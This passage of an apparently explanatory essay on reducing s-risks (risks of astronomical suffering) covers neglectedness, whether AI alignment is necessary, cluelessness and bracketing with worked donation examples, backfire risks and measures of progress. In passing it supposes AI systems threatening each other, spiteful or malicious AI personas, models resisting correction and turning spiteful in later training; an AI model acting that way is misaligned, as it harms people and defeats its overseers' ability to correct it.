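Work on s-risks could also achieve a lot because it is neglected. People usually take the best opportunities in a field first, and since few people work on s-risks, good opportunities may remain. The argument is weaker for broad work such as reducing polarisation, which many people who have never heard of s-risks already do. It is strongest for narrow problems that nobody else has much reason to solve, such as how to stop AI systems from threatening each other. But even these problems may be neglected partly because it is so hard to see what would help.

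### Whether AI alignment is enough, or even necessary

Solving alignment would remove some of the dangers. An AI that nobody controls might run huge numbers of programs that suffer to carry out its plans, or get into a destructive conflict with another AI. With those threats gone, people would have more time to decide how to settle space humanely. But people with ordinary values might still fill the galaxy with life because they think life is good, without making sure that the lives are worth living.

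Reducing suffering risks may not require alignment. An AI that ignored its makers' wishes could still lack spite and have no inclination to carry out threats. DiGiovanni thinks that roughly shaping an AI's preferences in this way may require solving only part of the alignment problem. Inoculation prompting gives this idea some support, since it made models less malicious even though they still wrote insecure code. However, a developer who can't control an AI's main goals may also be unable to guarantee that its harmless traits will survive further training. The claim that alignment is unnecessary is plausible, but it hasn't been tested in systems powerful enough to resist correction.

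### The objection from cluelessness

Clifton stepped down from running the Center because he no longer thought anyone could tell whether such work does more good than harm. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, illustrate the problem with an example from Mogensen. A donor can choose between a charity that provides bed nets against malaria and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets look like the better choice because they save a life for a few thousand dollars, but saving lives also affects population growth, which could speed up technological progress or use up resources. These distant effects may matter far more than one life, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall.

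The usual advice is to estimate the probabilities and choose the option with the higher expected value. Kollin and colleagues answer that any exact figure would be arbitrary. They represent a person's beliefs with imprecise probabilities, meaning a whole set of probabilities that fit the evidence. In their illustration, resources have a 30% chance of running out if the donor pays for a wish, and a chance of anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for nets. (One donation could never matter this much, but the exaggeration keeps the numbers simple.)

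| Who is affected | Value if the donor pays for nets | Value if the donor pays for a wish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Child who wants a wish | 0 | 1 |
| Future generations, if resources run out | −100 | −100 |
| Future generations, if they don't | 50 | 50 |

If p is the chance that resources run out after a donation for nets, that donation is worth

10 − 100p + 50(1 − p) = 60 − 150p

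The nets are worth 15 if p is 30% and −60 if p is 80%, while paying for a wish is worth 6. The nets are therefore the better choice only if p is below 36%, and the evidence doesn't show whether it is. Kollin and colleagues count one option as better only if it is at least as good at every probability in the set and strictly better at some, so on their account neither donation is better. Saving a second child wouldn't change this, because the nets' value would then range from 25 to −50, which still includes 6.

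Work on s-risks is even more vulnerable to this objection, because nearly all its intended benefits are in the distant future. In his guide, DiGiovanni answers that people can focus on near-term events that lock in lasting states. He also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which finds this answer inadequate. People may know that a particular lock-in would be terrible without knowing whether their own actions make it more likely. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and invite a first strike, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon.

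People also know they haven't thought of every important possibility, and they have no principled way to assign a probability to the ones they've missed. DiGiovanni (2026) builds a more general argument on this in *Cluelessness*. To prefer one action to another for everyone's sake, a person should expect that a far better reasoner with the same evidence would prefer the first action's total consequences. DiGiovanni thinks people understand those consequences too crudely to expect this, so they are never justified in preferring one action on these grounds. They can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

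If we don't know whether an action's unknown effects are good or bad on balance, we can't assume that they cancel out. Some people argue that hunches about what helps must be at least slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has been able to check a hunch about an action's total consequences, and that the considerations people think of may be a biased sample. This seems right about the very distant future, but it doesn't show how wide the range of reasonable probabilities should be, and the conclusion depends on that.

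### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues propose that people base a decision on the consequences they aren't clueless about and set aside, or "bracket", the others. In the example, the donor would set aside future generations, compare 10 with 1, and choose the nets.

Bracketing can be done bottom-up or top-down. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit for certain and gives 10 to either Bob or Cy, depending on an event whose probability nobody knows. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of the two men would have missed out under A. In bottom-up bracketing, the decision-maker considers each person separately. It is unclear which option is better for Bob or for Cy, so the decision-maker sets them both aside and chooses A, which is better for Ann. Yet B produces 20 units in total and A only 11, whatever happens. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, in which the decision-maker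 looks for the largest groups for whom the comparison is clear. Here that is all three people together, so the decision-maker chooses B. The pseudonymous Impartial Partially defends the bottom-up version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), arguing that reasons to help come from individuals and that only Ann has a clear complaint.

Either version can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone who follows such a ranking could make a series of trades that leaves them worse off than when they started, though Kollin and colleagues show how planning ahead avoids the loss.

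They think bracketing favours near-term work because people are generally more clueless about the far future than about the next few years. Someone who set aside the far future would lose almost every reason to work on s-risks but would still have reason to provide bed nets or improve conditions for hens. A comment on the EA Forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* adds that work on AI risk would then struggle to compete with the best animal welfare projects.

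But bracketing may not lead to such clear advice. DiGiovanni notes that a donation for nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and a donor who can't weigh these effects is clueless again. He made this point as a judge in a 2026 essay competition on cluelessness, which drew 76 entries, according to Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026). The judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. Two of the three judges had co-written the bracketing paper, so the test, though demanding, was hardly neutral.

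### Degrees of justification

One of the prize-winning essays attacks the rule that an option must do at least as well at every probability in the set. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, imagines a choice between doing nothing for a group facing lifelong torture and an act whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under the rule, neither choice is better. Vinding thinks this is absurd and proposes that one option can be better than another to some degree. As a simple illustration, he compares the midpoints of the two ranges:

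degree = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's)

This avoids the absurd result, but it implies that the donor should pay for the wish, which is the opposite of what bracketing implies. The midpoint is −22.5 for nets and 6 for a wish. Half the width of the range for nets is 37.5, and the range for a wish has no width, so the degree is (−22.5 − 6)/37.5 = −0.76. The numbers are invented, and Vinding doesn't claim that midpoints are the best measure. Still, the result depends entirely on where the range ends, and Clifton objects that in practice those ends are hopelessly vague. Vinding's criticism of the strict rule is convincing, but replacing the rule helps only if people can say something about how far the good and bad possibilities extend.

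Vinding recommends improving our estimates and building up flexible resources, such as money and capable people, that can be redirected when someone discovers a new consideration. DiGiovanni replies that even these steps could have large unintended effects on which future becomes permanent.

### How efforts could backfire

Greater concern for digital minds might increase their suffering. An indifferent civilisation might create a billion digital minds and make 10% of them miserable, while one that values such minds might create a trillion and make only 1% miserable. The share of miserable minds would be ten times smaller, but their number would rise from 100 million to 10 billion. A civilisation that cares about digital minds also gives a ruthless rival something to threaten, as the compassionate AI North gave South in their dispute. And if the civilisation's AI had a slightly wrong idea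 of happiness, caring about more minds would lead it to make more of them suffer.

Partial progress on alignment can do harm because it could produce a near miss, an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that causes great suffering. Even full success could give a cruel ruler an obedient AI.

Publicity could polarize people. A campaign against space settlement may provoke supporters of settlement to lobby harder for it. If one political party adopted the cause of digital minds, the other might oppose it for that reason alone. DiGiovanni also worries that some people won over to a strong focus on suffering might trust their own predictions too much and take drastic action. He would rather promote arguments and thought experiments that open-minded people would welcome, whatever conclusions they reached.

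Careful design can avoid some of these problems. For example, people could encourage future settlers to help any suffering animals they find without encouraging anyone to settle space. The Center on Long-Term Risk has also studied when efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine those improvements.

### Goals that people with different values can share

Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, suggests working towards positive goals that stand in for lower s-risk. The direct goal is abstract and endless, and someone who achieves it may have nothing to show for it. Ajantaival looks for substitutes that are more motivating, easier to measure and useful to people with other priorities. They include:

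- wider moral concern
- cooperative norms for new technologies
- fewer incentives to ignore harm
- less fanaticism and less escalation of conflicts
- better reasoning in institutions

Someone who cares mainly about extinction, animals or democracy could support most of this list. That should reduce the danger of polarisation, but it also means many others already work on these goals, so extra effort may add less.

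Since risk factors may multiply each other's effects, Ajantaival advises keeping all of them fairly low instead of trying to eliminate one. This makes sense if a factor gets much harder to reduce as it shrinks, as fanaticism and cruelty probably do, but multiplication alone doesn't justify it. Suppose four factors each triple the risk, for a combined increase of 81-fold. Eliminating one lowers the increase to 27-fold, while spreading the same total reduction evenly, so that each factor multiplies the risk by 2.5, lowers it only to about 39-fold. But if the effort needed to eliminate one factor could instead bring all four down to 2, the increase would be only 16-fold.

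### Signs of progress and failure

The clearest progress so far is on malicious AI personas, where other researchers have built on the Center on Long-Term Risk's findings and Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training. Work on bargaining is at an earlier stage. At the end of 2025, the Center was drafting policies on safe Pareto improvements to propose to AI companies and planned to turn them into concrete requests in 2026. It has since published a research agenda and a guide to testing models, and it says its plans for 2027 may change.

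These research achievements are not evidence that there will be less suffering. For the research to reduce suffering, companies would have to adopt the methods, the methods would have to work in much more powerful systems, and those systems would have to keep the traits they had learned. Even a century in which no s-risk occurred would be weak evidence that the work had helped. If the work halved a 1% risk per century, the chance of such a century would rise only from 99% to 99.5%.

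Failure could be easier to spot. Models might turn spiteful again during later training, or make more aggressive demands after learning about safe Pareto improvements. Public concern for digital minds might grow while companies kept creating more of them in conditions that seemed to make them suffer. Any of these would be a reason to change or abandon the relevant project.

The approach as a whole might be failing if researchers kept discovering considerations that reversed their view of which projects help, and the reversals didn't seem to be getting rarer. DiGiovanni suggests studying forecasting methods in fields where such discoveries have been more or less common, to see which methods still work as the discoveries become more frequent. If none did, that would strengthen Clifton's case for working on something else.
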